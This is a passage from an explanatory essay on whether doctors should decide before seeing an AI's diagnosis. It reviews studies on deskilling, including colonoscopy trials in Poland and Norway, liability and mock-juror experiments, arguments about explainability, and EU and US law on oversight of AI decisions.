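| Veterinary radiologists | about 90% | 94% | 90% | 91% |
| Physicians and a language model | 75% | 87% | 82% | 85% |

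The students' range combines the unaided score of other groups with the unexplained 74.2%. The radiologists' unaided accuracy must have been close to 90%, because they changed so few answers. Deciding first gave slightly better results where the person was at least about as accurate as the machine, and slightly worse results where the machine was more accurate. None of these overall differences is statistically significant, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

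If accuracy is the only goal, it therefore makes most sense for the expert to decide first when the expert is at least as good as the machine, or when the machine fails on cases the expert handles well. As machines improve, fewer tasks will meet either condition. The model the physicians used was a version of GPT-4, and a stronger one would probably have increased the advantage of seeing its analysis first. Even within a single clinic, the machine may be better at common illnesses and the doctor at rare ones.

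A clinic can compare its doctors' accuracy with the machine's by having doctors decide first on a sample of cases and checking both sets of answers against later test results. If the machine is much more accurate, the clinic could show doctors the machine's answer earlier or ask a second doctor to settle disagreements. Making the first doctor defend a diagnosis against the machine is unlikely to recover all of the lost accuracy, because people often keep their first answer.

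Deciding first added little time. The veterinary radiologists spent about 190 seconds per X-ray in either order, perhaps because those who saw the machine's answers at once studied them more closely. Deciding first delayed the physicians by about a minute per case, which added only 9% to the time they took when the model went first.

Bringing in a second person takes more time. In the ten data sets, 22% to 49% of cases needed one. If a diagnosis takes ten minutes and a third of cases lead to a disagreement, the hybrid confirmation tree adds an average of three minutes and 20 seconds per case. That is more than twice the delay in the physicians' trial, but only a third of the time needed for a second doctor to read every case.

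## Does the expert keep the skill?

Even if deciding first does not make decisions more accurate, it could be worth the extra time if it keeps doctors able to diagnose flu without the machine and to notice when the machine is wrong.

### Three reasons for doing worse without the machine

A doctor who does badly when the machine is unavailable may have lost a skill, never acquired it, or stopped using it. Each possibility requires a different measurement.

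| What happened | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | A doctor can no longer tell flu from a cold | Unaided tests before the machine arrives and some weeks after its removal, compared with doctors who never had it |
| Skill never acquired | A trainee has always seen the machine's answer | An unaided test of trainees who learned with the machine and trainees who learned without it |
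| Lost habit | A doctor still can, but no longer looks closely | Repeated unaided tests after the removal, to see whether the doctor soon recovers |

A single test on a doctor's first day without the system cannot show whether the doctor has lost a skill or a habit. Lost skill requires retraining, but a reminder may be enough to restore a habit.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a likely case of lost skill. A group of accountants who had used automated software for more than a decade had forgotten how to do several routine tasks when they no longer had it. The article also describes a trial at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted engineers averaged 50% and the others 67%. The task involved a software library that was new to the engineers, so the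 assisted group had failed to acquire a skill rather than lost one. That group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, which people need to do to check a machine's work.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

The most discussed evidence on practising experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days and not others. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

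The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and in 22.4% after (145 of 648). This is a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This observational study had no comparison group of doctors who never had the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, and more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. After adjustment for age and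 sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. But the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination, or how long the doctors had spent looking.

The detection rate on days with the software also raises doubts. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, less than the 28.4% they had found before they had any help. They may have become less careful even with the software on, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The drop was also largest in the two centres that started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

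In a letter of the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on software to spot growths may pay more attention to hidden parts of the bowel or to deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails or misleads them. The Polish study cannot confirm this reading, because it did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses and ask for trials.

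### Colonoscopy in Norway

A Norwegian trial found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

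| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group's results after its removal differed significantly from those before.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish decline may therefore disappear once they stop using the software, which would mean that they had lost a habit rather than a skill.

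The two studies differ in other ways too. The software never improved the experienced Norwegians' results, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The inexperienced doctors gained about 17 months of ordinary practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss. The trial also had no group that worked without the software throughout. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a drop from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

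Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after their hospital introduced similar software and found that the doctors' detection without the software did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, calls the result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve over three years anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills, the Polish one.

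### Shorter experiments

Experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI can establish cause more firmly, but most last minutes and involve students or online volunteers. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems alone or with the language model GPT-5, then removed the model without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, with 585 people, those who had used the model solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone.

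Fifteen minutes is too short to forget fractions, so the participants had missed some practice or become less willing to make an effort. In an earlier version of the experiment, those who had used the model also skipped more problems, but in this version the difference could be due to chance.

How people used the model seems to matter. Those who mostly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as people who had worked alone. The groups had scored about the same on a short test at the start, but people chose how to use the model, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar association for logic puzzles, where people who requested help did worse once it was removed.

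The most relevant result for a system that asks experts for reasons comes from *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), a study of the board games Connect Four and Othello. Players who explained their thinking to the AI assistant did better when they later played without it. This too is only an association, and the paper calls for experiments that prompt people to explain their thinking and then measure whether they improve.

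Some effects of AI use last longer than a session. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as Cognitive Crutch*, randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study with or without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group remembered less on a surprise test 45 days later. But the results depend on the task. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which people did better with AI help and showed no change in skill afterwards.

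### Students and songs, three weeks later

None of these studies varied who answered first, but Goldberg and colleagues did in a further experiment with songs. Two groups of students had each identified 65.6% of the bands correctly without help. They then took two weekly tests of 12 songs each. One group of 16 answered before seeing the machine's choice, and the other group of 26 saw it first. Both groups learned the right answers after each test. In a third test with the same 24 songs, the students who had answered first scored 84.4% and the others 78.1% (p = 0.015).

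The p-value probably exaggerates the evidence. Goldberg and colleagues do not name the test they used or describe any correction for repeated answers by the same student. The 42 students gave 1,008 answers, and treating all of these as independent gives p ≈ 0.014, close to the printed figure. But a student who knows the bands well will get many songs right, so the answers are not independent. A standard correction divides the number of answers by

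1 + (n − 1) · ρ

where n is the number of answers per student and ρ is the correlation between two answers by the same student. With n = 24 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.3. The 1,008 answers are then worth about 305 independent ones, and p rises to about 0.18. Even a ρ of 0.03 would push it above the usual limit of 0.05.

The experiment also did not test whether experts keep their skill, because the students were not experts. They had already heard every song in the final test and been told who played it, so a student could do well by remembering 24 answers without getting any better at recognizing a band in a new song. A doctor, by contrast, has to diagnose new patients. Goldberg and colleagues do not report assigning students to the two groups at random, and with groups this small, the students who answered first may just have had better memories.

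### Explanations without answers

A larger set of experiments found no learning from deciding first. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat. Participants answered one question on each fact without help, another with help from a simulated machine, and a final one on different meals to test whether they had learned the fact. The machine was always right, but the researchers told participants only that it was usually right.

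| What participants saw | People | Better decisions with help? | Learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation before deciding | 251 | Yes | No |
| Recommendation and explanation after a first decision | 268 | Yes | No |
| Explanation only, before deciding | 221, then 300 in a repeat | Yes | Yes |

Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who see a recommendation can just act on it, whereas people who see only an explanation, such as "avocados are a significant source of fat", must work out what it means for the two meals. Deciding first evidently did not make people do this work, perhaps because they could compare their answer with the machine's and move on. In the exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who decided first also did not do significantly better on the final unaided test.

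The participants were laypeople learning simple facts, and they took the final test in the same session. The experiments therefore show how people acquire knowledge from a machine, and an expert with years of practice may respond differently. But the experiments count against the assumption that deciding first is enough to make people think about the explanation that follows.

### Practice needs feedback

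Deciding first gives a doctor practice at diagnosis, but practice improves a skill only if the doctor finds out which diagnoses were wrong. This may explain part of the difference between the two sets of experiments. Goldberg's students found out the right answer for every song, while the people judging meals received advice they knew could be wrong.

In another nutrition study, *The role of explanations in casual observational learning*, Burgermaster, Gajos and colleagues found that telling people whether they were right did not improve their learning, but adding an explanation did. Explanations by other laypeople worked about as well as those by experts.

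The machine's answer is a poor substitute for the truth if the machine learned the doctor's habitual errors from the doctor's own diagnoses. The doctor would practise those errors, and the machine would seem to confirm them each time. A machine trained on test results could correct the errors.

Real outcomes can also leave gaps in feedback. A laboratory tells the doctor whether a growth removed during a colonoscopy was an adenoma, but nobody reports the adenomas the doctor missed. A doctor could examine a section of the bowel unaided and then have the software review the recording, which would reveal some of the missed adenomas.

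People may also try less hard when they expect help. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment on breast-cancer screening in which physicians detected less when they expected computer support. Requiring a first decision does not remove that expectation. A doctor who knows that the machine will check every diagnosis may decide carelessly, and could then lose skill despite always deciding first.

### Proposals for keeping skill

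The most common proposal is regular work without the software. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the software off, on real patients or in simulation, and separate checks of how well doctors perform with and without it. In another of the letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend similar sessions for trainees and formal assessments of their competence.

The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that days without the software are enough to keep the skill. After the software arrived, the doctors still performed 47% of the examinations without it, and detection fell in those examinations. If the software caused that decline, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. However, this was ordinary work without special training or feedback, so deliberate practice might do better.

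Other proposals concern how people become experts. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, worry that AI is removing the junior jobs in which people develop the judgement to supervise it. They propose an "AI-calibrated apprenticeship", in which beginners use AI under human mentors who make sure it builds the beginners' judgement instead of replacing it. They call this proposal exploratory and have not tested it. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, recommends explanations designed to teach as well as to justify an answer. Her recommendations are based on research in psychology, not on a trial of experts' unaided skill.

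Two designs have some experimental support. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study of high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI help lowered students' later scores without AI, while a tutor that guided them towards the answer largely avoided the harm. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, people learned from explanations given without recommendations. Both results concern acquiring knowledge, and neither shows that an experienced doctor would keep a skill for years. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

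### A trial that could settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues suggest randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without the machine, in random order. This design suits a lost habit that returns quickly. It is less suitable for a lost skill, because a doctor who starts with the machine would carry the loss into the period without it. A trial of deciding first should therefore keep each expert in one group:

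1. All participants diagnose a set of cases without help. The cases have answers confirmed by laboratory tests or later outcomes.
2. The researchers randomly assign each person to work without a machine, in the machine-first order or in the expert-first order. Both machine groups use the same machine.
3. Half of each group also receives the confirmed answer to each case with an explanation, which separates the effect of feedback from the effect of the order.
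4. The participants work this way for at least six months.
5. The researchers remove the machine and test everyone on new cases within a week, and again about six weeks later.

A decline that persists through the last test would suggest that experts have lost skill. If they recover by then, that would suggest they had only lost a habit, although they could also have relearned the skill quickly. Trainees would need a separate trial or analysis, because they can fail to improve without losing any skill.

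The trial would have to be much larger than the colonoscopy studies, which included 19 and 13 doctors. Suppose unaided accuracy is 80% in one group and 75% in another, each expert diagnoses 100 test cases, and two answers by the same expert have a correlation of 0.05. The correction used for the students then gives a divisor of 5.95, and the trial would need about 65 experts per group, or 195 across the three groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Adjusting for each expert's initial test score would reduce that number.

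## Who is accountable for a decision reached this way?

Expert-first systems record disagreements between the doctor and the machine. A doctor who can still diagnose flu without help may hesitate to overrule the machine if a court could later hold the disagreement against them.

### What the record contains

The record for the flu patient might look like this. The times, the confidences and the doctor's last reason are invented.

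| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Doctor | Flu, because of the temperature of 100.6 °F, the strong headache and the strong chest discomfort |
| 10:02 | Machine, hidden from the doctor | Flu, 0.55 |
| 10:03 | Doctor, after a question from the software | Chest discomfort changed from strong to mild |
| 10:04 | Machine | Cold, 0.53. Flu would require about 101.5 °F |
| 10:06 | Doctor | Flu, because two people in the patient's household have it |

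A reviewer can see from this record who changed what. The software's question led the doctor to correct a finding, the correction changed the software's answer, and the doctor kept the diagnosis for a new reason. If the last entry were "cold" without a reason, the reviewer would know that the doctor had given way and could ask why. A file with only the final diagnosis would not show any of these steps.

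The same record can hurt a doctor who was right to overrule the machine. In the earlier example, the doctor is right about 95% of patients and the machine about 85%. Among 2,000 patients they disagree on 370, and the doctor is right about 285 of those. Always overruling the machine therefore leads to 85 errors in these disagreements, compared with 285 from always deferring to it. But patients sue over errors, so a court would see only some of the 85 cases, and in each one the record would show that the machine had the right answer. To defend a policy of overruling the machine, the doctor would also need the records of the 285 cases in which the machine was wrong.

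Radiologists at a European congress in March 2026 worried that a recorded disagreement with the software could be used against them, as Carey reports in *ECR* (2026). The radiologist Hugh Harvey answered that trends matter more than single cases. If a whole department keeps disagreeing with the software, the software is probably at fault, but if only one radiologist does, the fault may be the radiologist's. That radiologist may also be the best in the department, so someone has to check the disputed cases against later results.

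The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* advises US practices to consider whether radiologists should report their agreement or disagreement with the AI. It also suggests monitoring how often radiologists override the AI, to find models that perform badly and people who need training.

### How mock jurors assign blame

Most malpractice cases end in private settlements or take years to reach a verdict, so researchers present invented cases to mock jurors. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the brain-bleed case, but just over 56% of people sided with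 the patient when the story did not mention AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

Learning the AI's error rate made jurors more lenient. When the AI had also missed the bleed, only a third of jurors who were told its false omission rate (the share of its negative results that are wrong) sided with the patient. A decision record should therefore include the AI's error rates at the time of the decision.

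A follow-up by the same group tested something close to the expert-first order. Jurors considered a case, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, in which an AI correctly flagged a brain scan, the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Some jurors were told that the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, and others that the radiologist had read it once before seeing the flag and once after. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had read it twice. Penn State says jurors were almost 50% more likely to blame the radiologist who read the scan once, but these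 figures give 41%.

Although the radiologist who read the scan twice was wrong both times, jurors were about as lenient as those in the earlier study who had read nothing about AI. They may have valued the independent first reading, or just the extra care. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because no group read about a radiologist who read the scan twice after seeing the AI's flag. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double reading also reduces blame when the AI misses the abnormality.

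In both studies, the AI was right whenever the radiologist contradicted it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues instead varied the AI's advice and the doctor's response in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). They repeated and extended an experiment with 2,000 US adults from Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who deteriorates after a doctor gives her either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor had accepted or rejected that advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

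| Dose given | AI's advice | US laypeople | German laypeople | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the physicians' 6.07, which must be a misprint on a seven-point scale.)

In each pair of rows, the doctor gives the same dose and the patient suffers the same harm. The US laypeople rated the doctor 0.42 points lower for contradicting the AI, whichever dose the doctor gave. The difference was significant among the German physicians only when the dose was nonstandard, and among the German laypeople only when it was standard.

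Tacconelli and colleagues also emphasize that when the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, all three groups judged accepting and rejecting its advice about equally reasonable. A doctor who rejects such advice is judged more reasonable for giving standard treatment but less reasonable for contradicting the AI. The researchers conclude that malpractice law gives doctors a strong incentive to follow an AI's standard advice and more freedom when its advice is nonstandard.

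Even the lowest average is above the middle of the scale, so these differences may matter only in close cases. The analysis excluded many participants, including almost half of the US adults, mostly under rules set in advance. Nobody in the story recorded a decision before seeing the AI's.

### Does fear of liability make experts give way?

Grayson Baird, a co-author of both mock-juror studies of radiologists, told Penn State that the consequences of disagreeing with AI give radiologists a reason not to do so, and that patients then face unnecessary scans and anxiety. The earlier formula for treatment thresholds shows how this could happen. A radiologist who considers a missed bleed 19 times as harmful as an unnecessary scan should order another scan when the chance of a bleed exceeds 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. If the prospect of a lawsuit raises that ratio to 39, the threshold falls to 2.5%, and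 more patients without a bleed get a second scan.

In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, physicians were wary of the legal risk when their own assessment differs from the AI's. But *Augmentation or erosion?* classifies the claim that AI increases defensive testing as an untested hypothesis. The mock-juror studies show that an incentive exists, but they don't show that doctors respond to it.

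Experts also defer to suggestions when no lawsuit is possible. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings among very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The ratings affected no patients, so fear of liability cannot explain the drop.

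People may also defer to a machine because they feel that it shares the responsibility. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people online whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants could change their initial judgement after seeing an AI's answer, which the researchers had manipulated to be right only half the time. About half also saw which features had influenced the AI. Participants who found the AI more transparent held it more responsible for the outcome, and those who held it more responsible switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often.

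The researchers assigned only the explanations at random, so the link between responsibility and errors is a correlation. Seeing explanations correlated weakly with holding the AI responsible (0.10, p ≈ 0.16) and with abandoning right answers (0.105, p ≈ 0.14). With 200 people, chance could produce either result, so the experiment does not establish that explanations make people feel less responsible. Matschak and colleagues recommend that software record a person's own judgement before showing the AI's explanation, and ask for a justification when the person changes their answer.

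### A machine that learns from its user

Suppose a doctor and the machine both diagnose a cold, and the patient turns out to have flu. The machine then trains on the corrected case and several like it. If a lawyer runs the case again a year later, the retrained machine outputs "flu", and the doctor appears to have ignored a warning that the machine never gave at the time.

In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), the philosopher Joshua Hatherley uses "update opacity" to mean that users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. An ordinary explanation covers one version of a model, so a doctor cannot learn from it why the system no longer raises an objection it raised last month. Hatherley discusses remedies, including explanations that compare the old and new versions on the same case, and finds that each has risks or serious limits.

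The American College of Radiology recommends that practices document each model's version and deployment date. This works for software with occasional updates, but a system such as BRIDGET trains on every decision, so it has a new version after every patient. Its operators would have to save a copy of the model at each disputed decision, or keep the starting model and the exact sequence of training cases to rebuild that version. Even then, the record should include the machine's answer and explanation as the doctor saw them.

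The machine's answer also comes partly from the expert's own past decisions, so a doctor who tells a court that the machine agreed may be citing their own earlier diagnoses. Bernstein's mock jurors blamed the radiologist less when the AI had missed the bleed too. A radiologist would get the same leniency if the machine had copied their habits, even though its agreement would not be independent support. If such a machine's answer differs from the doctor's, a court may mistake a departure from habit for an error. The record should therefore include how many of the machine's training cases came from that expert.

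Sometimes neither the expert nor the machine controls the result, as when a supervisor's rule determines the label in FRANK. The record should then include the rule, its author and the expert's own decision, or the expert will seem to have chosen the outcome. In *‘Let Me Explain’*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) studied loan consultants at a bank, seed sorters at a biotechnology company and recruiters at a consumer-goods firm. These experts were in a similar position, because they could not easily overrule an AI's decisions but still had to explain them to clients. Clients accepted the decisions more readily when the experts tailored their explanations to the clients' needs. Experts in this position answer to clients for decisions they did not make, and a client's acceptance is not evidence that the decision was right.

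### Understanding the machine or justifying the decision

Philosophers disagree about whether a person can responsibly act on a machine's answer without understanding the reasons behind it. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that they can if they have a justification. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. An appeal court, for example, examines whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not try to discover what motivated the judge. Similarly, people trust paracetamol because trials have shown that it works, although researchers do not fully understand how.

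They object that common explanation methods are presented as giving the machine's motivating reasons but actually give an approximation made afterwards. They would instead ask whether the machine is reliable and whether its use distributes benefits and harms in an ethically acceptable way. Answering that requires people to reason morally, and if the decision turns out to be unjustified, the people responsible for it are to blame. In *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra also argues that doctors can use opaque models accountably.

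Buijsman (2026) replies in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that a reliable machine does not guarantee reliable decisions. He cites an experiment in which people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55.5% accuracy alone and 53.9% with help from a machine that was 86% accurate. They had answered first and kept their answer in 72% of disagreements with the machine. He also argues that people need to know the reasons for a decision to contest it, because they can accept all the facts and still object to the reasoning. He concedes that current explanation methods have done little to improve how people use machines.

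Buijsman wants a person to be able to explain the final decision, even if nobody can explain the machine. One of his examples is a health insurer whose software pays strong claims automatically and sends the rest to an employee, who decides without the machine's help. Every rejected claimant can then ask a person for the reasons.

The two positions differ most when an expert changes a decision. If the doctor keeps the diagnosis of flu, the recorded reasons explain it and can satisfy both sides. If the doctor switches to "cold" because the machine is usually right about such patients, Babic and colleagues could accept that justification, provided that the machine is in fact usually right and its errors do not fall unfairly on one group. Buijsman would object that it gives the patient no medical reasoning to challenge. He would have the software ask the doctor for new reasons whenever the final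 decision differs from the first.

Stated reasons may also be false, but this matters less to Babic and colleagues, who judge the quality of the reasons and the pattern of outcomes. A loan officer who writes "insufficient salary" but rejects people for their accent could pass a review of any single file, but comparing accepted and rejected applicants with equal salaries could expose the practice.

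### The law in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system, and must remain aware of automation bias. The article does not specify whether the person or the system decides first, so a system that gives its answer before the person decides can comply too. The article also assumes that the overseer is competent to disagree with the system, and deskilling would undermine that competence.

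Other articles require high-risk systems to log events automatically and require providers of machines that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation (Article 15). This happens when a doctor accepts a wrong suggestion and the machine trains on that decision.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law regulates.

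The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to an explanation, but mainly for decisions that a machine makes alone. In the SCHUFA case (2023), one of two rulings that have clarified this right, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Having a person sign off at the end is therefore not always enough to avoid the rules.

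In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a counterfactual explanation, describing how different data would have changed the result, might be sufficient.

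An expert who decides first and really weighs the machine's objection probably falls outside these rules. The decision record could help prove this, but if the expert switched to the machine's answer almost every time, the record could support the opposite conclusion. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of a decision. This right covers most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, even when a person makes the final decision.

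Neither law settles who pays when a doctor's decision harms a patient, which is largely a matter for national malpractice law. In Germany, judges usually rely on independent, court-appointed experts, so Tacconelli and colleagues included physicians in their study. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning.

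### The law in the United States

A US patient must prove that the doctor had a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. A lay jury usually weighs the testimony of experts hired by each side. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) explains that the physician generally remains liable for negligence when AI is involved. Hospitals may share that liability, while the software vendor's liability is limited.

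The standard of care may also change. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for failing to use a highly accurate AI that would have prevented an error. That argument could be made against a doctor who decided first and then declined to look at the AI's answer.

A lawyer interviewed by Medical Economics (2026) advises physicians to document whether they used AI, whether they followed its recommendation, and why, and notes that some states have passed laws on this. An expert-first system collects most of that information automatically, but often not the reason for the final decision. The doctor should write that reason down before anyone knows the patient's outcome.
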